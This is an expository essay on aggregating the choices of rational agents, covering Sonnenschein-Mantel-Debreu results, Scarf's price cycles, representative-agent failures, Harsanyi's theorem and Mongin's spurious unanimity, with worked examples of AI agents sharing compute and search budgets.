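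This also explains why there must be as many agents as goods. With three goods, the trades worth zero at given prices form a plane, and it takes three arrows to surround a point in a plane. Two agents could only reach the trades between their two arrows. Likewise, n goods require n arrows. In *Individual Excess Demands*, Chiappori and Ekeland use this idea in a very short proof for smooth functions. They pick the agents' indirect utility functions almost arbitrarily and solve for the factors.

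The trick doesn't carry over directly to agents with fixed credit quotas, like the pair in the table, because each agent has to spend exactly its quota and its purchases can't be scaled freely. Chiappori and Ekeland cite their 1999 result that almost any pattern of total purchases is still possible near a given set of prices, as long as the pattern is a function with a convergent power series. They left open whether this extends to other smooth functions or to a whole range of prices.

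### Homothetic agents and a trader who profits

Mantel proved in 1976 that consistent agents can add up to inconsistent demand even when their preferences are well-behaved in the sense of being homothetic. As Hens (2001) states the theorem in *An Extension of Mantel (1976) to Incomplete Markets*, for any smooth Z satisfying Walras's law on a compact, convex set of prices, there are n agents with strictly concave, homogeneous utilities whose excess demands add up to Z. An analyst can fix the proportions of goods in each endowment beforehand, provided that no endowment is a combination of the others, but must leave the overall scale of the endowments free. Mantel's proof splits each agent's demand into a well-behaved part and a part that produces Z, then makes the endowments so large that the well-behaved part dominates.

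A small example shows how ownership can make total demand inconsistent. The coder owns 20 hours of computing and uses two hours with every search. The researcher owns 20 searches and uses two searches with every hour of computing. Both have homothetic preferences.

When an hour of computing costs 2 credits and a search costs 1, the coder has 40 credits. Its set of two hours and one search costs 5, so it buys 8 sets, or 16 hours and 8 searches. The researcher has 20 credits and its set of one hour and two searches costs 4, so it buys 5 sets, or 5 hours and 10 searches. Together they want 21 hours and 18 searches, which is one more hour and two fewer searches than they started with, so they buy an hour and sell two searches. If the prices are reversed, they buy a search and sell two hours.

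An outside trader who quotes these prices on alternate days gains one hour and one search every two days. This is a money pump like the dean's in Gustafsson's example, except that no member of the group has cyclic preferences. The members still lose, because each gets 13 sets over two days instead of the 13⅓ they could have had by trading only with each other at equal prices.

Hens notes that collinear endowments (the same mix of goods for everyone, in different amounts) restore a representative consumer here, because they fix each agent's share of the budget. Suppose the coder and the researcher each own 10 hours of computing and 10 searches. When computing costs 2, the pair now sells half an hour and buys one search. The total endowment and the tastes are unchanged, but now the trader has nothing to exploit.

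### Several equilibria

An equilibrium usually exists. Debreu, in *Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, gives a theorem that guarantees one given continuity, Walras's law, a lower bound on excess demand and a condition that the group wants every good. Little else follows in general. Buchner (2025), in *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science*, describes the economist Andreu Mas-Colell's result that, apart from degenerate cases, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1 and the indices sum to 1. The number of equilibria is therefore odd, but it could be 1 or 101. Castro and Gothen add that economies with infinitely many equilibria are rare in the classes they study.

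The market has three equilibria when the coder owns only computing and the researcher owns only searches. In one, both goods have the same price and each agent gets 6⅔ sets. In another, searches are free, so the researcher has nothing of value to trade and gets no computing, while the coder keeps all 20 hours and takes 10 searches. In the third, the roles are reversed, with computing free and the coder getting no searches.

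Which equilibrium the pair reaches depends on where prices start. Suppose an auctioneer raises the price of any good in excess demand and lowers the price of any good in excess supply, which economists call tâtonnement. If computing starts out slightly more expensive than searches, the pair wants more computing than there is, and its price rises further. This continues until searches are free. The equal-price equilibrium is unstable, so a forecaster who predicted it would be predicting the one outcome that prices move away from.

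### Prices that never settle

With two goods, tâtonnement at least ends somewhere. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that with three goods it may not. In the simplest of his examples, each of three agents owns one unit of a different good:

| Agent | Owns | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 1 | min(x₁, x₂) |
| 2 | good 2 | min(x₂, x₃) |
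| 3 | good 3 | min(x₃, x₁) |

Each agent wants equal amounts of its own good and the next one around the circle. Excess demand for good 1 is

Z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂),

where the first term is what agent 3 buys and the second is what agent 1 sells. The other two follow by rotating the subscripts. The only equilibrium has equal prices.

If each price changes at a rate equal to its good's excess demand, Walras's law keeps p₁² + p₂² + p₃² constant. Scarf's calculation shows that the product p₁p₂p₃ is constant too. If prices start at (2, 1, 1), their squares sum to 6 and their product is 2. At equilibrium the prices are equal, and equal prices whose squares sum to 6 have a product of about 2.83, so prices circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

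The circling comes from wealth effects. At prices (2, 1, 1), agent 1 is rich and wants good 2, so the price of good 2 rises. That enriches agent 2, who wants good 3, and so on around the circle.

A group that obeyed the weak axiom couldn't do this. Let p* be an equilibrium, where the group makes no net trade. At any other prices p, making no trade costs nothing, so it is affordable, yet the group chooses Z(p). By the weak axiom, Z(p) must then be unaffordable at p*, so p* · Z(p) > 0. Half the squared distance from p to p* changes at the rate (p − p*) · Z(p). By Walras's law this equals −p* · Z(p), which is negative, so prices would always move closer to equilibrium. If prices follow this rule and never settle, then the group is incoherent.

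Scarf gave further examples with smooth preferences and less extreme endowments, and concluded that instability seemed to be relatively common. But he also suggested that real agents may be more alike than the ones in his examples, in which case the problem would rarely arise. He listed cases where prices do settle. The most important is gross substitutes, where a higher price for one good always raises demand for the others. Agents that need goods in fixed combinations, such as computing and memory, don't fit that case well.

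Anderson and colleagues (2004) found the same cycle among human traders. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, people traded in a version of Scarf's economy through a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously. Average prices orbited or converged as the model predicted, and the orbits went in the predicted direction. This is fairly strong evidence because people in a double auction trade at prices that don't clear the market, which tâtonnement rules out.

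In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay replicated the orbits and then removed them by changing the market. Traders submitted schedules of how much they would buy at various prices, and a computer searched for prices that cleared all the markets at once. The search used both the level and the slopes of excess demand, so that excess demand for every good shrank at the same rate. Prices converged quickly, and the gains from trade were larger and more evenly shared.

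An operator could run the same kind of market for AI agents by asking each one what it would buy at a list of hypothetical prices. This would settle prices but wouldn't make the group coherent, because their answers would still add up to Scarf's excess demand, which no single utility function explains.

### Possible for some group, not likely for a given one

The theorem establishes that for every admissible pattern of demand, some group of agents produces it. Jackson and Yariv cite it as showing that the weak axiom is lost in aggregation, and others have used it to argue against representative agents altogether. But it doesn't follow that a given group's demand is strange, or that strange groups are common. The proof builds agents to fit a target pattern, with factors that vary with prices in exactly the way required to produce it, and nobody has a reason to expect such agents in an actual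 deployment.

The theorem is a bigger problem for an observer who sees only prices and totals. Tohmé describes the problem as one of "mock" economies, meaning that for any observed excess demand there is an invented group with the same totals and the same equilibria. Mantel, who had built a computer planning model for the Argentine government in 1971, concluded that prices alone don't describe an economy. He thought political, social and institutional facts would narrow down the possible economies. For AI agents, an operator can log most of the corresponding facts.

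### The size of an efficient group

One such fact is the number of members. If k agents share a budget and always reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, then under the usual convexity assumptions they behave as if maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that can change as Negishi's do. In 1998, the economists Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori worked out how such a group differs from a single maximizer.

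The test uses the Slutsky matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises slightly and the budget rises just enough to keep the old bundle affordable. For a single maximizer this matrix is symmetric, so a compensated rise in the price of searches changes purchases of computing exactly as much as an equal compensated rise in the price of computing changes purchases of searches.

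If the weights never changed, the group would be a single maximizer and its Slutsky matrix would be symmetric. Only relative weights matter, so at most k − 1 of them can change independently. Each one that changes adds a rank-one matrix, made from how purchases respond to the weight and how the weight responds to prices. The group's Slutsky matrix is therefore the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank at most k − 1. In Canadian spending data, Browning and Chiappori found that single people passed the symmetry test, while couples failed it but passed the weaker test for two members.

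An observer of AI agents would need to log prices, the total budget and total purchases, with enough independent variation to estimate every entry of the matrix. The observer would also need to know k, the number of agents, but not what each agent bought. Subtracting the matrix's mirror image from it leaves a matrix of rank at most 2(k − 1). That limit can be broken only if there are at least 2k + 1 goods, so the symmetry test needs five goods for a pair and 25 for a dozen workers. The test is useless for thousands of instances with separate goals, and for the pair in the table at the start, which bought only two goods.

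### Logs of individual budgets

Knowing how much money each agent had can rule out total demands that would otherwise be possible. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed this in 1996 for exchange economies in which an observer sees prices, the total supply of goods and each agent's endowment or income, but not who consumed what. *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown 1997) develops the testable implications.

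Their method treats each agent's purchases as unknowns. The cost of each agent's purchases must equal that agent's budget, the purchases must satisfy Afriat's inequalities for that agent, and all the agents' purchases must add up to the observed totals. If no solution exists, no group of consistent agents with those budgets could have produced the data. Because the purchases are unknown, the inequalities now contain products of unknowns, so finding a solution is no longer a linear programming problem.

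No single consistent agent could have chosen both totals in the table, (9, 6) and (6, 9), but two consistent agents with 12 credits each could have produced them. Suppose the log shows instead that one agent had 5 credits each day and the other had 19. The small agent could afford at most 2.5 hours on day 1 and at most 2.5 searches on day 2, so the large agent bought at least 6.5 hours on day 1 and at least 6.5 searches on day 2. The large agent spent 19 credits each day on a bundle that would have cost at most 18.5 at the other day's prices, so it broke the weak axiom regardless of how the two agents split the totals.

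Some pair of consistent agents could produce these totals if each agent has more than a quarter of the budget (6 of the 24 credits) on both days, but no pair could if either agent has 6 or fewer on either day. An operator who sets quotas already has a record of each agent's budget. If agents earn their credits, the operator would have to record what each one owned or sold in every period.

### The spread of purchases

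In his 1994 book *Market Demand*, Werner Hildenbrand instead asked what properties of a whole population, rather than of its members, would make total demand satisfy the law of demand. Under this law, if prices change from p to q and budgets stay the same, then (p − q) · (X(p) − X(q)) < 0, where X is total purchases. Roughly, the group buys less of what gets more expensive. If the total budget is constant, this implies the weak axiom.

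Consider a small price change in the direction v. Each agent's substitution effect, its response with wealth effects removed, already has the right sign. The wealth effect can have the wrong one. If x is the agent's bundle and m its budget, the wealth effect contributes

−(v · x)(v · ∂x/∂m) = −½ ∂(v · x)²/∂m.

Wealth effects therefore support the law if the average of (v · x)² rises when every agent gets slightly more money, meaning that purchases become more spread out as budgets grow. Hildenbrand found support for this in British and French household surveys.

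The pair in the table looks like a case where it fails. If each agent covers its main need first and spends extra credits on the other good, the gap between its computing and its searches narrows as it gets richer.

A population of identical agents can satisfy the condition solely because of how its budgets are distributed. Suppose many instances of one model have the same demand function, and their budgets are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum. Adding up the growth of (v · x)² over all budgets gives the value of (v · x)² at the maximum budget, which can't be negative. The law of demand then holds for the total, even if an individual instance violates it.

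Checking Hildenbrand's condition requires data on each agent's budget and purchases, not just totals, but only at one set of prices. Economists have to compare richer households with poorer ones and assume that the poorer would behave like the richer if they had the same budget. An operator of AI agents can avoid this assumption by giving a random sample of agents a few extra credits and logging what they buy.

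The condition doesn't cover agents that earn their credits by selling what they own, because their budgets change with prices. For such agents, Quah gives conditions under which excess demand still satisfies the weak axiom near an equilibrium price, even when endowments aren't collinear. Neither result guarantees a utility function for the group, because with three or more goods, total demand can satisfy the weak axiom and still violate GARP.

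## When a representative agent fits the behavior but misleads

Economists adopted the representative agent because they wanted forecasts that would still hold after policy changed. Until the 1970s, they often forecast with equations fitted to past economy-wide data, such as the relationship between unemployment and inflation. Robert Lucas argued in 1976, in what became known as the Lucas critique, that these equations describe how people decide under the policies of the time. If a government tries to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation, people come to expect the inflation and the old relationship no longer holds. Economists responded by modeling things that policy presumably wouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out people's decisions afresh under each policy.

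*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) explains why economists built models with only one consumer. To compare an economy before and after a policy change, modelers wanted it to have a single, stable equilibrium. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem had shown that ordinary assumptions about individual consumers don't guarantee one. An economy with a single maximizer does have one, so modelers assumed that the whole economy behaved like a single maximizer. Kirman objected that this assumption has no formal justification, makes tests hard to interpret, can make a policy look better for people when it is worse, and can give wrong predictions when policy changes.

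### Similar members are not enough

Similar agents don't necessarily act like one agent as a group. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that any pattern of excess demand the theorem allows can come from agents with identical preferences and fixed shares of total income, even if those shares differ only slightly. The shared preferences can't be homothetic, because agents with identical homothetic preferences satisfy Gorman's condition. But being copies of one model doesn't guarantee that a thousand agents with budgets 1% apart will be coherent as a group.

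This result shows what is possible, but real totals usually look more consistent. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that national consumption data rarely violate the strong axiom, which rules out loops of revealed preference, but this is weak evidence for a representative consumer. If a country can afford more every year, it could never have bought a later year's bundle in an earlier year, so no loop can appear.

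Variety among the members can also make totals more regular. Kirman describes a 1991 result by the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont, in which agents' preferences are so spread out that total demand has a unique and stable equilibrium. The agents don't have to maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. In the extreme case, the total matches the choices of a single agent that always spends fixed shares of its budget, although this agent doesn't meaningfully represent any of the members.

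### Testing two claims at once

Testing a representative-agent model means testing a theory of individual behavior together with the assumption that the group behaves like one agent. If the test fails, either could be wrong. Kirman's example is the permanent income hypothesis, which says that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Total consumption in the United States responds less to changes in income than this hypothesis predicts for a single consumer. Some economists tried to explain this with a single consumer who plans for very distant changes in income. Richard Clarida instead modeled people of different ages who each followed the hypothesis, and their combined consumption was about as smooth as in the real data.

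Combining simple agents can also produce complicated behavior over time. Suppose two agents each buy an extra hour of computing on Monday to clear a backlog. Each day after that, one halves its extra purchases and the other cuts them by a tenth. Their total goes from 2 hours to 1.4, then 1.06, then 0.85. Each agent's purchases fall by a constant percentage, but the total falls by 30%, then 24%, then 19%. An observer who models the pair as a single agent would have to give it a longer memory or a more elaborate plan than either member has.

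### Preferring what every member dislikes

Kirman also objects that a representative agent can match the group's choices exactly and still prefer situation A to situation B when every member prefers B to A. Dow and Werlang (1986) showed in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer* that the representative's utility can rise while every actual consumer becomes worse off. Economists call such a representative Pareto inconsistent.

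Kirman illustrates this with a diagram of two budgets and the totals that two people buy under each. But neither total is affordable in the other situation, so a representative that agreed with the members would also fit those purchases. Jerison's example is more convincing because it specifies the group's demand at every price, which determines how the representative ranks the two situations.

Suppose two AI agents have 100 credits each, and an hour of computing and a web search each cost 1 credit. Agent 1 spends about 80.7% of its budget on computing. Agent 2 needs three hours of computing for every search, so it buys 75 hours and 25 searches.

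Then the price of computing doubles, and both agents need 175 credits to be as well off as before. Agent 2 needs that much to buy its old bundle. Agent 1 can replace some computing with searches, but it still needs 100 × 2^0.807 ≈ 175 credits.

Jerison also assumes that an agent sharply cuts its computing and buys searches instead if it falls even slightly below its original utility. The agent still needs 175 credits, because full compensation keeps it from falling below that level, but the assumption greatly reduces the number of credits the representative needs.

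To see why, suppose the price of computing rises in small steps, and after each step the representative gets just enough credits to cover the extra cost of what it is buying. It buys the average of the two agents' purchases, which starts at 77.9 hours. Covering a price rise of 0.01 therefore takes 0.779 credits for the representative but 0.807 for agent 1. If each agent gets the representative's amount, agent 1 is slightly underpaid, and after enough steps it cuts its computing. That lowers the average, so the next payment is smaller. Soon agent 2 is underpaid and cuts back too. By then the representative is buying hardly any computing, so further price rises cost it almost nothing. When the price reaches 2, it needs only about 112 credits.

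Suppose an operator doubles the price of computing and raises each agent's budget to 140 credits. The representative prefers the new situation, while both agents prefer the old one. The operator couldn't detect this disagreement from total purchases, because the pair's demand is consistent with a single maximizer, as Jerison checked numerically.

### How large the conflict can be

Jerison's example needs an inferior good (here, searches), meaning one that an agent buys more of when it gets poorer. Jerison shows that large conflicts can't arise over the price changes in typical applications if budget shares are fixed and no good is inferior. They also can't arise if the representative's own preferences are homothetic.

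Suppose a group has 100 credits in total and its representative always spends half on each of two goods. If both prices start at 1 and one doubles, the representative needs 100 × √2 ≈ 141 credits to be as well off as before. The group's old purchases would now cost 150 credits, so if the group has more than that, at least one member could buy its old bundle with credits left over and be better off. If the group has less than 133 credits, its new purchases would have cost less than 100 credits at the old prices. At least one member could then have bought its new bundle before the change with credits to spare, so that member is now worse off. Any budget that leaves every member exactly as well off must therefore be between 133 and 150 credits, within about 6% of what the representative needs.

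This makes the objection less serious for standard macroeconomics. In 1987 Lucas calculated that a representative American consumer would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6% a year. Jerison looked for groups of consumers who would disagree with that representative as much as possible, and in those examples the gap in required wealth was at most 3.4%.

AI collections may be less well protected. An agent that calls a weak model only when it can't afford a strong one treats the weak model's calls as an inferior good. Similarly, an agent that replaces paid reviews with cheap automatic checks when credits are short treats those checks as an inferior good.

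Dow and Werlang prove that if the representative is never Pareto inconsistent, its preferences match some social welfare function, which scores outcomes by the members' utilities. It is then a normative representative agent. Samuelson showed in 1956 that a group has such a representative if its income is always divided to maximize a social welfare function, as an orchestrator could do with a budget. But Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023) shows that a representative can exist even if no social welfare function would justify the way the group divides its income, so finding a representative doesn't show that the budget is divided well.

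An overseer with logs of each member's choices doesn't need a representative agent to judge welfare. *Empirical welfare economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) uses such logs to test whether an allocation could be Pareto-efficient for some set of utilities that fits the logs. The test uses only the comparisons that past choices and convexity support, so it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

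### A representative of the same kind

Economists usually give the representative the same kind of utility function they give individuals. If people have constant relative risk aversion, for example, they assume that the representative does too. Jackson and Yariv ask when this is possible. Let V(x, a) be the utility that an agent of type a gets from x, where a might measure its risk aversion or patience. Their representative needs some type ā and some fixed weights λᵢ, each less than 1 and together adding up to 1, such that

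Σλᵢ V(xᵢ, aᵢ) = V(Σλᵢxᵢ, ā)

for every way of giving the agents amounts x₁, x₂ and so on. They prove that this requires

V(x, a) = c · x + h(a),

where c is the same for every agent. Each extra unit of a good must therefore add the same utility no matter who gets it or how much they already have. An agent's type can only add a constant, which has no effect on its choices.

Suppose two agents have equal weights and each gets utility √x from x credits. If both have 50 credits, their average utility is about 7.07. If one has 100 and the other has none, it is 5. The average holding is 50 credits in both cases, so no function of that average alone can match the average utility in both. Such a function exists only if moving credits between the agents never changes their total utility.

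When agents share a single outcome, the condition is looser. Jackson and Yariv then require a representative for every mix of types, and they assume that utility changes continuously with a and that, for at least one outcome, it always rises or always falls as a increases. Under those assumptions, utility must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x). Constant relative risk aversion still fails. In that case

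V(x, a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a),

and an agent with a higher a is more cautious. If a group maximizes a weighted sum of such utilities, its relative risk aversion at a shared reward x is

Σλᵢaᵢx^(−aᵢ) / Σλᵢx^(−aᵢ).

If two agents have equal weights and risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, the group's risk aversion is 0.5 at a reward of 1 credit, about 0.24 at 100 credits, and about 0.76 at 0.01 credits. It changes because the formula weights each agent's risk aversion in proportion to what that agent gains from a little more reward. At high rewards, the cautious agent gains almost nothing from more, so the bold agent has more influence on the group's choice.

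A forecaster who had only seen the group choose among rewards near 1 credit might conclude that its risk aversion is always 0.5. An agent with that risk aversion would value a 50% chance of 100 credits at 25 credits. The group values this gamble at about 34, so it would turn down a sure 30 credits that the forecaster expected it to take.

The theorem still allows a representative whose risk aversion isn't constant. The weighted sum of the two agents' utilities is a fixed utility function with this property, and the group is coherent because it maximizes that function.

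Jackson and Yariv's theorem for private goods is also narrower than their paper's title suggests, because the equation must hold for every division of the goods, including divisions that nobody would choose. The coder and researcher, who always spend fixed percentages of their budgets on each good, do have a representative that also spends fixed percentages. The theorem doesn't apply to this representative because it only has to match what the two agents buy at market prices.

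### When policy changes the group

A representative agent that fits all past choices can still mispredict choices after a policy change, because the policy may affect some members more than others. Kirman cites Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe's model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy stocks. The requirements restrict only some investors. After the change, the economy still has a representative, but a different one, so predictions based on the old one are wrong.

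Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, measured how large such errors can be. They simulated an economy of households with identical preferences but different productivity and savings. Each household either worked a fixed number of hours or didn't work, and none could fully insure against a fall in earnings. The researchers then fitted a representative-agent model to the simulated totals for output, consumption and employment.

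The model fitted 50 years of quarterly data very well, and much better than a flexible statistical model. But its parameters didn't describe the households. Each household's labor supply elasticity (how strongly its desired hours respond to pay) was 0.4, while the representative agent's was about 1.6 to 1.9, and slightly above 2 with a much longer run of data. Total employment depended mostly on how many households were close to the point where a job was worth taking. The fitted model also attributed some of the fluctuations in employment to changing tastes, although tastes in the simulation never changed.

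The researchers then changed taxes and government transfers in the simulated economy and refitted the model. When they cut the tax on labor from 29% to 22%, employment rose from 60% to almost 64%. The new workers were less productive on average, so the estimated productivity of the whole economy fell even though the technology was the same. The estimated labor supply elasticity also changed, although both parameters were supposed to be unaffected by policy.

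Predictions based on the original parameters were often far off. When transfers rose from 36% to 50% of government spending, welfare in the simulated economy rose by the equivalent of 5.8% more consumption. The representative-agent model predicted a gain of 3.1% to 3.2%. It ranked the labor tax cut as the best of five policies, but the increase in transfers was better. The model left out much of the benefit to households that had little protection against bad luck.

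The model's uncertainty estimates were no help because they assumed the parameters would stay the same. When Chang and colleagues allowed for a shift in the parameters, the prediction ranges became wide enough to include the true effects on consumption and output. The errors also depended on the policy. Raising the capital tax hardly changed employment, and the parameters stayed nearly the same.

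### When the average is enough

The best defense of the representative agent comes from a 1998 paper by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. They simulated an economy in which households had different amounts of wealth and couldn't insure against losing income. Average wealth was almost enough to predict prices, even though doing so should require knowing how wealth is distributed. Economists call this approximate aggregation.

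Preston and Roca (2006) explain it by showing that a household's saving is almost a linear function of its own capital, so moving capital from one household to another barely changes total saving. Gorman's condition nearly holds, even though the households are very unequal. Households close to their borrowing limit behave differently, but they own too little to affect total saving much.

When Chang and colleagues let households choose any number of hours, the representative's labor supply elasticity was 0.37, close to the true 0.4, and policy changes affected the parameters much less. So diversity makes a representative agent fail only when members differ in how they respond at the margin and those differences affect the totals.

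Later models that include more differences between households depart from approximate aggregation. Krusell and Smith found that total consumption departs significantly from the permanent income pattern if households also differ in patience. Other models separate cash from assets that are costly to sell, so even a fairly wealthy household may spend much of a small windfall. Aggregation is also harder in models with many generations, because people of different ages save differently. *Heterogeneity, Transfer Progressivity, and Business* adds taxes and transfers that vary realistically between households. The labor market in its baseline model behaves considerably differently from the one in a version with identical households.

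Average wealth can be enough to forecast an economy under fixed rules, but this approximate aggregation doesn't establish that the economy acts like an agent with stable preferences. Chang and colleagues solved their model with Krusell and Smith's shortcut and found that average capital gave fairly precise forecasts under a given policy. Yet the representative agent mispredicted the effects of changing that policy in the same economy.

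### Inferring the goal of a swarm

The same problem can arise when an observer infers a goal from the past behavior of many AI agents. Suppose a swarm has 1,000 instances with equal budgets. Each instance spends 80% of its budget on computing when coding and 20% when doing research. If 700 instances are coding and 300 are doing research, the swarm spends 62% of its total budget on computing, whatever the prices. An observer could fit the utility function c^0.62 · s^0.38 and predict every total correctly for months.

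If the operator then gets more research requests and reverses the mix, the share falls to 38%, although each instance handles each kind of task as before. As when the scheduler moved credits between the coder and the researcher, someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the group's goals had changed. Assigning some of the tasks to a new model could have the same effect. The observer would do better to forecast each kind of task and each model separately and add up the results.

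A price change can also alter the mix indirectly, much as the tax cut drew less productive workers into jobs. Suppose 100 instances each finish 10 tasks a day. Computing then gets cheaper, and the orchestrator adds 50 instances of a weaker model that finish 4 each. The average falls from 10 tasks to 8, although none of the original instances has slowed. A forecast that treats the swarm as one agent with fixed skill would overestimate the gain from cheaper computing.

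The fitted goal may also describe the individual members poorly. Suppose each instance spends a new random percentage of its budget on computing every day. If the percentages average 62, a large swarm will again spend about 62% on computing, whatever the prices. Its totals would look like those of a maximizer with a stable goal, but the individual instances could easily violate GARP. An overseer who looked for that goal in the instances wouldn't find it in any of them.

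## Group choice under risk, different beliefs and different time preferences

Budgets and prices let each agent choose for itself, but many groups must choose one plan for everyone, usually without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose an orchestrator picks a plan for a coder and a researcher who share a project. If the orchestrator maximizes expected utility and respects both agents' attitudes to risk, its utility function can take only one form.

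### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each member maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Everyone faces the same lotteries, so they agree on how likely each outcome is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, apart from a constant. If the group also prefers any option that some member prefers and nobody opposes, the weights are positive.

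A case with two agents makes it fairly clear how the sum arises, though the philosopher John Broome, quoted in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, remarked that it arises from the mathematics "in a not very intuitive fashion". Suppose both agents score the status quo at 0. Plan C is worth 1 to the coder and 0 to the researcher, and plan R is worth 0 to the coder and 1 to the researcher. Let the group's utility be 0 for the status quo, w₁ for C and w₂ for R.

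If a plan is worth 0.6 to the coder and 0.3 to the researcher, a lottery with a 60% chance of C, a 30% chance of R and a 10% chance of the status quo gives each agent the same expected utility. Both agents are indifferent between the plan and the lottery, so the group must be too. The lottery's expected utility for the group is 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂, so that is also the plan's utility for the group. If a plan's scores are negative or too large to match in this way, mixing the plan with C, R or the status quo brings them into range, and the same formula follows.

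The weights depend on each agent's arbitrary unit of utility, so equal weights mean nothing until someone has decided how to compare the agents.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, relates the result to collectives of rational agents in general. For such collectives, the most important premise is the second, that the group maximizes expected utility. Harsanyi assumed this, so the theorem can't establish it. A group that always picks an efficient plan but bargains afresh each time may end up with different weights, as a market can in Negishi's result, and then no single utility function explains its choices. An orchestrator that scores every plan with the same weights satisfies all the premises.

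### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that this kind of group can't care about fair chances. Suppose the coder and the researcher both want the only free slot on a fast machine. The slot is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the weights are ½ each. Giving it to either agent gives a group utility of ½, and so does tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both agents a chance.

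A group can have this preference if it doesn't maximize expected utility. For example, it could rank lotteries by the product of the members' expected utilities. The toss would then score ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the slot to either agent would score 0. One fixed function still ranks all the lotteries, so the group is coherent in a broad sense. But it violates the sure-thing principle, under which a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.

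Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the principle applies to groups as much as to individuals, and that valuing randomization for its own sake leads to highly counterintuitive policies. If the coder wins the toss, the group can give it the slot or toss again, and a group that prefers tossing to giving would toss forever. To stop, the group must treat "the coder gets the slot after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "the coder gets the slot".

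That distinction passes Gustafsson's test if the members care how the slot was allocated. But then their own utilities already include fairness, and so does Harsanyi's sum. Diamond's objection is strongest when the members care only about the slot but the group still cares about fairness. AI agents that compete for computing time may well care only about getting it, and an operator who wants to allocate it fairly among them would have to give up either the toss or expected utility.

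### When members disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's framework assumes that all members face the same lotteries, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out. Agents with different training or information often won't. For example, the coder might put the chance that a software library will get an update this week at 90%, while the researcher puts it at 10%.

If a bet affects only the coder, and it gains 1 if the update arrives and loses 8 if it doesn't, the coder expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1. The researcher is indifferent, and a tiny payment would make it prefer the bet too, so a group that respects unanimity must accept. If the group gives the coder any weight, it will accept only if its probability of an update is at least about 8/9. Bets with stakes closer to 9 to 1 raise that minimum toward 0.9, and bets against the update rule out anything higher, so the group must use the coder's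 probability exactly.

But bets that affect only the researcher force the group's probability to be 0.1. The group can't hold both probabilities, so one agent must have no weight, and the group copies the other. Even this fails if the group must also accept a change that helps the ignored agent and leaves the other indifferent.

In 1979, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They showed that such a procedure must be dictatorial if the group has to adopt any belief that all members share and can never reject an option that everyone prefers.

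Philippe Mongin's 1995 theorem applies even to a single group with given beliefs and values. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities. According to the summary in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), if the members disagree enough, a group that respects their unanimous strict preferences must take its probabilities or its utilities from one member, which is a form of dictatorship. If the group must also respect a preference that some members hold while the rest are indifferent, no group can meet all these conditions.

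### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin thought unanimity was the premise to give up. He imagined a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. Some citizens dislike the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that it will disappear. The others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra trade, which wouldn't threaten it. Everyone wants the bridge, but for contradictory reasons. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

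Under Savage's axioms, infinitely many such cases exist whenever two members' probabilities differ at all and the two rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

Mongin tentatively proposes respecting a unanimous preference only when the members agree on both the probabilities and the utility rankings behind it. The impossibility then disappears, because its proof has to apply unanimity to at least one genuine case and one spurious one. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimity only when a choice depends on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

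This makes the group an ordinary maximizer again, but it will sometimes refuse an option that all its members want. Parties that are deciding whether to build a shared AI system may not accept that, since they can build separate ones instead.

### One policy for two sets of beliefs

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) kept unanimity and worked out what a shared machine would then have to do. Critch and Russell (2017) developed the result in *Servant of Many Masters* and illustrated it with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it between them. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

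If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the color.

To see what the robot is maximizing, plot each policy as a point showing what Alice expects by her beliefs and what Bob expects by his. The robot can randomize between policies, so the points fill a convex region. Every efficient policy is on its edge and maximizes some weighted sum of the two expectations,

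w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

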